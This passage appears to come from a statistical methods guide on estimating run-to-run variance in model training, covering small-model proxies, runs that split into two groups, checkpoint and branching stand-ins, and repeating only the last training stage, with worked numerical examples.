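Much of this agreement may come from the test itself. Two models of the same size with different pretraining seeds gave different answers to 10 or 11% of the questions. If their errors were independent from question to question, accuracy on MNLI's roughly 9,800 test questions would have a standard deviation of about 0.2 points. This is the test-set variation that Jordan described, and it will be similar at every size if the test is the same and the models disagree equally often. The agreement therefore doesn't show that underlying differences in quality also match.

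The sources of disagreement changed with model size. When Zhong and colleagues changed only the fine-tuning seed, 7.2% of answers changed in the smallest model and 8.6% in the largest. A small model could therefore slightly understate how much individual answers vary when a team repeats only the fine-tuning.

Small models can also overstate variation. *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five pretraining runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. Late in training, runs of the larger models became more alike, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. The differences were greater for rare words than for common ones, and for nouns, verbs and adjectives than for words such as "the" and "of". A behaviour that depends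 on particular rare words could therefore vary more between runs than the average prediction does.

Those runs come from PolyPythias, where van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers among the ten largest models. None of the 40 smaller runs was an outlier. If the failure rate were the same at every size, that would put a 95% upper limit of about 7% on it. At the largest size, two failures in ten runs give a 95% interval of 2.5% to 56%. The difference is moderate evidence that failures are more common at the largest size (p = 0.04), which the smaller runs alone did not show.

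Van der Wal and colleagues also tested whether small models could help identify bad runs of a large one. They fitted a statistical model to measurements of the small models' weights to sort checkpoints into five states, then used it to classify the largest model's checkpoints. The time each large run spent in each state explained more than 90% of the variance in final scores when the statistical model was fitted to networks with 31 million to 160 million parameters, but only 18% when it was fitted to those with 14 million. Relating time in each state to final scores required the large runs' own scores, and it worked only with at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps. The method may help explain why a large run failed, but a team can't use it to predict how many large runs will fail.

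Researchers often have repeated runs only for a small model. *Deriving Scaling Laws for OpenEuroLLM Models* (2026) measured the effect of the seed with five runs of a 50-million-parameter model. The runs' prediction error had a standard deviation of 0.0027, almost all of it due to the seed, though the paper limits this conclusion to that scale and test-set size. It also found that larger models had less sampling noise, so a team should measure sampling noise (σ) on the large model, where one run is enough, and use the small models only for seed variation (τ).

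Haupt, Hartenstein and colleagues (2026), in *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance*, used models of two sizes to judge which benchmark questions are most useful. They used 4-billion-parameter models to estimate how easily training improves the answer to each question, and the 410-million-parameter PolyPythias runs to estimate how much the answer varies by chance. They knew of no other public collection with repeated pretraining runs and multiple checkpoints. Their estimates of chance variation are for individual questions, where results are less certain to match across model sizes than they are for average accuracy.

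### When runs fall into two groups

A small model can badly mislead when size changes how many runs learn a skill. Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40-digit numbers, with 200 seeds at each size. All the smallest networks failed. At three layers, some runs succeeded while others still failed, with few in between. The share of successful runs then rose gradually with size, although the most common result jumped from failure to success.

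Suppose a share q of runs belongs to the high-scoring group, and the two groups' averages differ by d. The high group's average is (1 − q)d above the overall average and the low group's is qd below it. The variance due to the gap is therefore

q(1 − q)²d² + (1 − q)q²d² = q(1 − q)d²

If runs within each group also have a standard deviation of s, then

τ² = s² + q(1 − q)d²

The second term is zero when every run is in the same group and largest when q is 1/2. If q rises from 0 to 1 as models grow, the run-to-run spread will therefore rise and then fall. The table uses the earlier example in which ordinary runs show the unwanted behaviour in 10% of outputs and odd runs in 60%, and adds a spread of 2 points within each group.

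| Share of odd runs, q | Average rate | Run-to-run spread, τ (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 10% | 2.0 |
| 1% | 10.5% | 5.4 |
| 10% | 15% | 15.1 |
| 50% | 35% | 25.1 |
| 90% | 55% | 15.1 |
| 100% | 60% | 2.0 |

If q is 1% for the small model and 50% for the large one, comparing large models takes about 22 times as many runs as a team would estimate from the small model. In practice the error could be worse, because a team that trains 20 small models has an 82% chance of seeing no odd run, in which case it would estimate τ at about 2 points. The small model can also be misleading when its τ matches the large model's. If q is 10% for one and 90% for the other, τ is the same, but most runs of one behave like the exceptions of the other.

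Model size can also move the threshold. Zhao and colleagues retrained Qwen models with 0.5 billion and 1.5 billion parameters. The larger models avoided the failures seen in the smaller ones on the same data mix, but showed a similar split when the data contained fewer multiple-choice questions. The larger models also made five passes through the data, compared with two for the smaller ones.

Results can also vary more between training runs for a larger model than for a smaller one. Zhao and colleagues trained 80 networks of each size to turn statements into questions, using examples that fitted both the correct grammatical rule and a simpler wrong one. On sentences where the rules gave different answers, the three-layer networks clustered around 70% accuracy. Most six-layer networks scored 100%, but some scored 0% because they consistently applied the wrong rule. If one in ten scored 0%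 and the rest 100%, the standard deviation would be 30 points. Success doesn't always become more common with size either, since in a counting task the share of successful runs fell and then rose as the networks became wider.

A smoother score does not necessarily remove the two groups. Zhao and colleagues still found them in the 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen models when they measured the probability assigned to the correct answer instead of accuracy. The same models' loss on general text formed a single smooth group, so a team could see stable training loss even though its runs fall into two groups.

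### Evidence from fine-tuning and reinforcement learning

Few studies repeat the same fine-tuning recipe with several seeds at more than one size. In *Correctness vs Efficiency*, scores varied more across seeds for the 7-billion-parameter model than for the 32-billion-parameter one. But each setting had only three seeds, so the ratio of the models' standard deviations is uncertain by a factor of about six in either direction. The models also had different starting points (Qwen 2.5 for one and CWM for the other), so size may not explain the difference.

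*Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* also does not separate the effect of model size from that of model family. The widest range of harmfulness scores came from a 1-billion-parameter Llama model, and the larger model was a 7-billion-parameter Mistral from a different developer.

Fine-tuning can also have thresholds. In *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*, Llama-2 seemed to be near one with 40% of labels flipped. A smaller model might reach its threshold at 25%, so its runs at 40% could all collapse and show almost no spread.

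### Using and checking a small-model estimate

An estimate from a small model is most credible for a smooth measure, such as prediction error or average accuracy, on a task that both the small and large models can do. It is least credible for a behaviour that the small model never shows, always shows, or shows in only some of its runs.

Even for a smooth measure, the team must decide how to convert the small models' spread to the large model when their averages differ. Suppose the small models show a behaviour in 5% of outputs, with a run-to-run spread of 2 points, and the first large run shows it in 20%. The large model's spread would be 2 points if the spread stays the same in points, 8 if it stays the same relative to the average, and about 7 if it stays the same in log-odds, the logarithm of p/(1 − p). A comparison needs 16 times as many runs with a spread of 8 points as with 2, so this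 choice can matter more than the precision of the small-model estimate. Repeating the recipe at two small sizes may show which conversion fits better, if their averages differ.

One large run can show whether the large model behaves roughly like the small ones, and a second allows a weak check of the spread between runs. If the standard deviation estimated from the small models is 8 points and this also holds for the large model, two large runs will differ by less than 22 points 95% of the time, ignoring sampling noise. If the true standard deviation is 16 points, they will still be that close 67% of the time. A test with the same 5% false-alarm rate would detect this doubling 47% of the time with three large runs and 67% with five.

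The check is no better at detecting that runs fall into two groups. The spread is largest when the groups are equal in size, yet even then two large runs have an even chance of landing in the same group. A wide gap is more informative. If two large runs differ by 40 points when the small models suggest a spread of 8, chance is a poor explanation, and the team should stop relying on the small models.

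The large runs also count towards the main experiment, so the check uses no extra compute. As more of them finish, the team can combine the two estimates by treating the small-model variance as if it came from a few large runs. For example, if the small models have a standard deviation of 8 points, the team could give that estimate four degrees of freedom, the same as an estimate from five large runs. If three large runs have a standard deviation of 14 points, the combined variance is (4 × 64 + 2 × 196)/6 = 108, which gives a standard deviation of 10.4 points. The choice of four is a judgement about how closely the variances match at the two sizes. A team with little reason to expect a match should use a lower number, so that the large runs soon outweigh the small ones.

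## Checkpoints and partial re-runs as stand-ins

LoRA runs and small models save compute by changing the recipe. A team can also keep its recipe and reuse part of a run, by scoring the checkpoints saved during training, redrawing only the data order, starting several runs from one half-trained model, or repeating only the last stage. These repeats share some training history, so any luck in that history affects all of them. A good stand-in has the same spread as full runs, and its scores move with theirs from seed to seed. These repeats usually fail the first test because they vary too little.

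### What a common history hides

Suppose several runs have part of their history in common and then continue independently. The law of total variance splits the run-to-run variance into

τ² = τ²_shared + τ²_later

Here τ²_shared is the variance between the average results that different histories lead to, and τ²_later is the average variance among runs that continue from the same history. Repeats from a single history vary only through τ²_later. If h is the share of τ² that comes from the history, then for k repeats from one history

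expected variance between the repeats = (1 − h)τ²

variance of their average = (h + (1 − h)/k)τ²

The h in the last formula is a floor because more repeats don't shrink it. Leaving out sampling noise, the table applies both formulas to five repeats in the running example, where τ is 8 points.

| Share of variance from the common history | Spread between the repeats | Standard error the team would calculate | True standard error for the recipe |
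|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 8.0 | 3.6 | 3.6 |
| 10% | 7.6 | 3.4 | 4.2 |
| 50% | 5.7 | 2.5 | 6.2 |
| 90% | 2.5 | 1.1 | 7.7 |

Extra repeats make the calculated error more misleading. With a share of 50%, increasing the repeats from five to 20 cuts the calculated error from 2.5 points to 1.3, while the true error only falls from 6.2 to 5.8.

These formulas describe an average over possible histories, so they may not hold for a single one. If a half-trained model could still either learn a task or collapse, its continuations could differ more than full repeats do. Repeats from a single history usually understate τ, but in a case like this they can overstate it.

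The missing variance is an error only if the claim covers other histories. Each design supports a claim of its own:

| Design | What differs between the repeats | Claim that the spread supports |
|---|---|---|
| Checkpoints of one run | The step at which training stops | How much this run's score depends on when it stopped |
| Same seed again | Rounding in the hardware's arithmetic | How closely someone can reproduce this run from its code and seed |
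| One random choice redrawn | For example, the data order | How much data order matters with these initial weights |
| Branches from one checkpoint | Random choices after the branch | What further training does to this half-trained model |
| Last stage repeated | Random choices in the last stage | What the last stage does with this starting model and dataset |
| Full repeats | All random choices | What the recipe produces |

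### Checkpoints from a single run

Checkpoints are the most tempting of these stand-ins because they need no extra training. Let the score of run i at checkpoint t be

μ + bᵢ + cᵢₜ

where bᵢ is the run's lasting departure from the recipe's average and cᵢₜ is a passing fluctuation. The final model's score contains both, so τ² is the variance of b plus the variance of c. Checkpoints of one run all have the same bᵢ and can only reveal the variance of c.

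The main evidence in favour of checkpoints comes from pretraining. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) used 23,000 GPU-hours to train 20 language models with about a billion parameters each, ten with different initial weights and ten with different data orders. For each of a set of standard benchmarks, they calculated how much the score fluctuated over a run's last 20 checkpoints and how much it differed between runs. Benchmarks with larger fluctuations also had larger differences between runs. A linear fit between the two had an R² of 0.82 for initial weights and 0.86 for data order. Heineman and colleagues concluded that checkpoint noise can substitute for seed noise and takes less compute to measure.

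That is true for ranking benchmarks by how noisy they are, but R² does not measure whether the two kinds of noise are equally large. If the spread between runs were three times the checkpoint noise on every benchmark, R² would be 1. A team that used checkpoint noise as τ would then plan a ninth of the runs it needed.

The definitions also suggest that checkpoint noise underestimates τ. Before comparing runs, Heineman and colleagues averaged each run's last 20 checkpoints, which removes most of the fluctuation c. Their seed noise therefore mainly measures the variance of b, while their checkpoint noise measures the variance of c. A final model's score varies with both b and c, so even if the two variances were equal, checkpoint noise alone would understate τ by a factor of 1.4.

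Some of the correlation probably comes from the tests themselves, because a benchmark with few questions gives noisy scores across both checkpoints and seeds. Over the last 30 checkpoints of a 7-billion-parameter model, the standard deviation of the scores was 6.3% of the average on HumanEval (164 programming problems) and 0.3% on HellaSwag (about 10,000 questions). But test size can't be the whole explanation, because a machine-written benchmark of more than 30,000 questions was noisier than a 300-question subset of the science test ARC Easy.

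The correlation is also across benchmarks for a single recipe, whereas a fine-tuning team usually has one behaviour to measure and several recipes whose run-to-run spreads it doesn't know. Checkpoint noise can still help the team choose between two ways of measuring the behaviour, since a measure that varies a lot between checkpoints will probably also vary between runs.

A single unusual checkpoint can dominate the estimated standard deviation. Heineman and colleagues tested how well five checkpoints drawn from a set of 30 reproduced the standard deviation of the full set. For most benchmarks, the estimate from five was never more than twice the full figure. For MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, it was more than twice the full figure in 17% of draws and never came within 20% of it. The chance that a draw of five includes any particular checkpoint is also 17%, so one checkpoint probably scored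 very differently from the other 29. A team should therefore plot the scores before calculating their standard deviation.

### Autocorrelation and trend

Heineman and colleagues assumed independent checkpoint scores when they calculated how many checkpoints to use. Neighbouring checkpoints are only some training steps apart, so if one scores above the run's usual level, the next probably does too. Statisticians call this *autocorrelation*. It makes the checkpoints look more alike than the fluctuation really is:

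expected variance between checkpoints = (1 − r) × variance of c

where r is the average correlation between the fluctuations of two checkpoints in the set. Suppose the correlation is 0.8 between neighbours, 0.64 between checkpoints two apart, and so on. Five neighbouring checkpoints would then show only about 34% of the variance of c, and 30 would show about 77%. The average of those 30 would be about as precise as the average of four independent ones.

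Wider spacing between checkpoints reduces the correlation. But many recipes lower the learning rate towards zero at the end of training, and the weights hardly change, so the last few checkpoints are nearly the same model. Their similar scores are not evidence that another run would score similarly.

A trend has the opposite effect, because if a score is still rising or falling, the standard deviation across checkpoints includes the change due to learning. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) provides a clear example. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to break down a language model's internal activity into simpler features. Chanin trained four of them on 1.5 billion tokens each and scored 28 checkpoints of each on standard quality measures.

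One measure, spurious correlation removal, got worse with training for two of the four autoencoders at the measure's usual setting. In the steeper case it fell by 0.065 per billion tokens, or nearly 0.1 over the whole run. A steady fall of that size would give 28 evenly spaced checkpoints a standard deviation of about 0.03 even with no randomness. When Chanin repeatedly evaluated a different, fixed autoencoder, the standard deviation of the same measure was 0.008.

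A team can reduce this problem by fitting a line through the scores and measuring the scatter around it, or by using only checkpoints from a stretch where the score has levelled off. Both methods are hard to apply to a behaviour that appears suddenly. In Schreiber and Goldstein's study, emergent misalignment usually appeared partway through training, so the checkpoints of one run usually include models with and without the behaviour.

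Chanin also separated fluctuations within a run from differences between runs, using four versions of one autoencoder type, three training seeds per version and ten checkpoints per run. For most of the 34 measures, the seed and the checkpoint together accounted for more of the variance than the version did. Only seven measures separated the versions clearly enough to rule out chance.

On nine measures, a different version scored best with each of the three seeds. In a single-seed experiment, one version could have won at all ten checkpoints without winning with either of the other seeds. If the winner for each seed were chosen at random from the four versions, all three winners would differ 3 times in 8, so these measures gave no sign that any version was better. The 120 scores in this panel come from 12 runs, so the sample size for a claim about the versions is 12.

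### Why checkpoint ensembles vary less

Research on *ensembles*, groups of models whose predictions are averaged, helps explain why checkpoints are so alike. An ensemble improves accuracy only if its members make different mistakes. Building one from several checkpoints of a single run takes much less compute than training each model separately, so researchers wanted to know whether checkpoints differ as much as separately trained models do.

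*Deep Ensembles: A Loss Landscape Perspective* (Fort, Hu and Lakshminarayanan, 2019) compared checkpoints from a single training run with runs that started from different initial weights. Many different settings of a neural network's weights give low error, and they lie in separate regions. Runs with different initial weights ended in different regions and made different predictions. Checkpoints from one run made similar predictions even when their weights were far apart.

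Later work extended this to runs that separate partway. In *Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2020), Frankle and colleagues copied partly trained image classifiers and continued training the copies with different data orders. Copies made after an early phase of training ended up in one connected low-error region, so that phase had determined the region even though most of the training was still to come.

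In a related result, Marosi and Antal found that checkpoints from the same run of a small chess model were similar enough for a correction learned at one to work on later ones. They trained models without any training signal for replies to check, then restored that signal at one checkpoint and recorded how the weights changed. Adding the same change to later checkpoints, with no further training, raised the probability of legal replies from about 0.35 to 0.61.

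Runs that share a starting point can still end up in different regions. The 100 BERT models of McCoy and colleagues all started from the same pretrained weights but split into two groups. Checkpoints from any one run would have shown only one group.

For the same reason, checkpoints don't help a team find odd runs. Twenty checkpoints of an ordinary run count as one run in the table of detection chances.

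Averaging the scores of several checkpoints is useful because it removes part of the fluctuation c. Heineman and colleagues tested whether the ranking of small models trained on different data predicts the ranking of large ones. For the average over 30 benchmarks, scoring the last five checkpoints instead of only the final one raised the share of correctly ordered pairs from 68.9% to 71.3%. On most individual benchmarks the change was under one percentage point. They point out that this reduces only one of many sources of noise. The average also describes a stretch of training rather than the single model a team might release.

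### Redrawing one random choice

A partial re-run can keep some random choices and redraw others. *The FID Lottery* did this in three experiments with its image generator. Each experiment redrew the initial weights, the order of the training images or the noise that the training method adds, and kept the other two fixed.

| What changed between runs | Standard deviation of FID | Share of the full standard deviation | Share of the full variance |
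|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 0.438 | 100% | 100% |
| Training noise | 0.336 | 77% | 59% |
| Initial weights | 0.294 | 67% | 45% |
| Data order | 0.221 | 51% | 25% |
| Nothing (same seed) | 0.047 | 11% | 1% |

A team that redrew only the data order would underestimate τ by half, so it would plan only a quarter of the runs that a comparison needs. It would also save no compute, because a run takes the same amount whether one source of randomness is redrawn or all of them are. Redrawing one source helps identify which source matters, but a team estimating τ should redraw them all.

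The three variances add up to 129% of the full variance, and *The FID Lottery* concludes that the sources overlap. Interactions between sources would have this effect. If a certain data order is harmful only with certain initial weights, the resulting variance appears in both experiments, so the sum counts it twice. The excess could also be due to chance. If each experiment had about 25 runs, the excess of 29 percentage points would be smaller than its standard error.

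Most runs with different data orders scored almost the same, but a few were distinctly worse, and *The FID Lottery* compares those few to training failures. Three or four re-runs would often include none of the bad ones, so data order would appear to hardly matter.

### Repeating the same seed

For the last row of the table, *The FID Lottery* trained the model 24 times with identical random choices. The runs still differed, because graphics processors working in parallel don't always add numbers in the same order, and the rounding errors build up. The final weights typically differed by 5 to 6% of their overall size. The scores barely differed, and some of their spread of 0.047 comes from sampling. If the study scored each run on ten sets of images, as in its main experiment, sampling noise alone would give a spread of about 0.038.

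When Islam fine-tuned phi-1.5 with AQLoRA, by contrast, three runs with the same seed had a standard deviation of 0.24 points, and six runs with different seeds had one of 0.25. Islam concludes that the error bars reflect randomness from the hardware and that the seed causes almost none of the variation.

Three runs are too few for so strong a conclusion, as Islam's vanishing variance ratio showed. The 95% interval for the ratio of the two standard deviations is about 0.33 to 6, so variation between same-seed runs could account for all of the variance or only about a ninth of it. But even the lower end is three times the ratio in *The FID Lottery*, so fixing the seed clearly did less to stabilise Islam's scores than it did there.

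One possible explanation is that phi-1.5 varied so little between seeds that most of the spread came from borderline questions, whose answers can change with tiny rounding differences. In support of this, 132 of 1,709 labels changed when Alderete and colleagues repeated a seed. If each change was equally likely to be a gain or a loss, two such runs would typically differ by about 0.7 points in accuracy, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about half a point. That is close to the 0.65 points they measured across different seeds at the best learning rate.

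Same-seed repeats can give a rough lower limit for τ, but usually not an estimate of it. If two of them differ by 10 points, full repeats will probably differ at least as much, but if they agree, changing the seed may still change the score a lot. Each one also takes as much compute as a full repeat, so they are mainly useful for checking whether others can reproduce a published run, or whether a comparison that relies on shared seeds holds the random choices constant.

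### Branching from a shared checkpoint

A team can save compute by branching, which means training one model partway, copying it, and continuing each copy with new random choices. Five branches from the midpoint of a 20-GPU-hour run take 60 GPU-hours in total, compared with 100 for five full runs. How well the branches stand in for full runs depends on how much of the final spread arises in the first half of training, which they share.

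Rankings of seeds over time give a partial answer. *The FID Lottery* ranked its runs at intermediate steps and compared each ranking with the final one at 2 million steps. The correlation (1 is perfect agreement, 0 is none) was 0.39 to 0.61 at 200,000 steps, depending on model size, and 0.65 to 0.81 at 1.1 million. The square of an ordinary correlation is the share of the final variance that the earlier score predicts. The partly trained weights contain more information than the score, so the history's share h must be at least as large as that square.

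If we treat the rank correlations as ordinary ones, branches from 200,000 steps would have, on average, at most 79 to 92% of the full standard deviation, and branches from 1.1 million steps would have at most 59 to 76%. Even early branching can miss a noticeable part of the spread in these models, and a team that branches after the halfway point would plan at most a third to three-fifths of the runs it needs.

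Marosi and Antal instead used branches to study how a model's progress affects what it can learn next. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on web text, keeping words that name a country's capital in the text but not training the models to predict them. They then restored that training signal at six checkpoints in each of two source runs and measured how much training the model needed to reach a set accuracy, as a percentage of what a new model needs.

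| Checkpoint | First source run | Second source run |
|---|---|---|
| Third from last | 15% | 22% |
| Second from last | 11% | 12% |
| Last | 1.8% | 1.1% |

The models branched from the three earlier checkpoints never reached the target. The six branches of one source run form a single curve, so they don't count as six repeats. The difference between the two columns indicates how much the results vary by chance. The columns differ by a factor of at most 1.6, while the amount of training falls by a factor of 8 in one and 20 in the other. Two source runs are enough to show a large fall, but they leave its size uncertain.

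For their smaller models, Marosi and Antal fitted one statistical model to 312 branches from 27 source runs. They gave each source run its own baseline, which guards against treating branches from the same run as independent.

Branching works best for comparing two ways of continuing training from the same checkpoint. Marosi and Antal also taught some copies a scrambled list that assigned each capital to the wrong country. Starting from the final checkpoint of one source run, the scrambled list took 12 times as much training to learn as the true one. For a new model, it took 1.3 times as much. Both copies started with identical weights, so chance differences between source runs can't explain the gap between them.

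If the history affects both arms equally, the gain is the same as from sharing seeds between them, with the history's share h replacing the correlation γ. In the running example, with four runs per arm and 500 samples per run, the difference between arms has a standard error of 5.8 points. If the arms branch in pairs from four shared checkpoints and h is 50%, the standard error falls to about 4.2 points. The checkpoints should come from four separate source runs, because a result from a single source run applies only to that half-trained model, and another might respond differently to the same two treatments.

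### Repeating only the last stage

Many training recipes have several stages, and the last often takes the least compute. *Subliminal learning*, first reported by Cloud and colleagues, is a typical example. A teacher language model is told to love, say, pandas and then writes lists of numbers. A student model fine-tuned on those lists becomes more likely to name the panda as its favourite animal, although the lists never mention animals.

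Van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría (2026), in *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models*, repeated the experiment with three models of 4 to 8 billion parameters. For each favourite, the teacher wrote 30,000 lists, and the researchers kept 10,000 after filtering. They trained five students on these same lists. The seed set the starting values of each student's LoRA matrices and the order of the lists. They scored each condition on 5,000 answers and calculated 95% intervals from the five students.

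Those intervals account for random variation in training a student but not in drawing a dataset. They support a claim such as "students trained on these 10,000 lists come to prefer pandas", but a claim about what this teacher passes on in general needs several datasets. If the dataset accounted for half of the variance between complete repeats, the intervals would be too narrow for the general claim by a factor of about 2.5.

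Training five students, each on its own dataset, would have taken the same number of fine-tuning runs and captured both kinds of random variation. Compute was probably not the obstacle, since the project used about 518 GPU-hours for 1,094 combinations of model, task, trait and seed, or under half an hour each. The team could have drawn a different 10,000 lists for each student from the 30,000 it already had, as the reward-seeking study did when it drew different documents from one pool for each of its five runs.

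The weakness affects the paper's general finding, that preferences can spread through unrelated data, less than some of its other conclusions. Van der Weijden and colleagues treat each favourite as one replication of that finding, and each favourite has its own dataset, so it rests on many datasets. Some of the effects are also very large. One student model from the Qwen family named Donald Trump as its favourite politician in about 78% of answers, compared with 0.06% for a control student.

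Results for any single favourite animal are less certain. Students trained on lists from teachers with a preference for elephants, dogs or tigers became less likely to name those animals. Each of these reversals comes from one dataset, so the cause could be the animal or an unlucky set of lists. Training more students on the same lists would make the reversal look more certain but wouldn't show which explanation is right.

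The repeated last stage in the midtraining study by Baines and colleagues has the same limit, with a fixed midtrained model in place of a fixed dataset. A team that can afford more than one first stage can calculate how often to repeat the last one. The formula for n* applies one level up:

best number of last-stage repeats per first stage = √((c_first/c_last) × (τ²_later/τ²_shared))

where c_first is the cost of the first stage and c_last is the cost of one last stage with its evaluation. Suppose 18 of the 20 GPU-hours in the running example go to the first stage and two to the last, and each stage contributes half of τ². Leaving out the small cost of evaluation, the formula gives three repeats. With 200 GPU-hours, the team can train seven first stages, fine-tune each three times and draw 152 samples from each of the 21 models. The standard error for the recipe is 2.6 points, slightly better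 than the 2.8 from nine complete runs.

If the team instead trains one first stage and repeats only the last stage, the standard error can't fall below 5.7 points, however many repeats it adds. The team also can't detect this problem, because it can't estimate τ²_shared from a single first stage. Two or three first stages with several repeats each would give at least a rough estimate of both variances, and all of those runs could count towards the final result.
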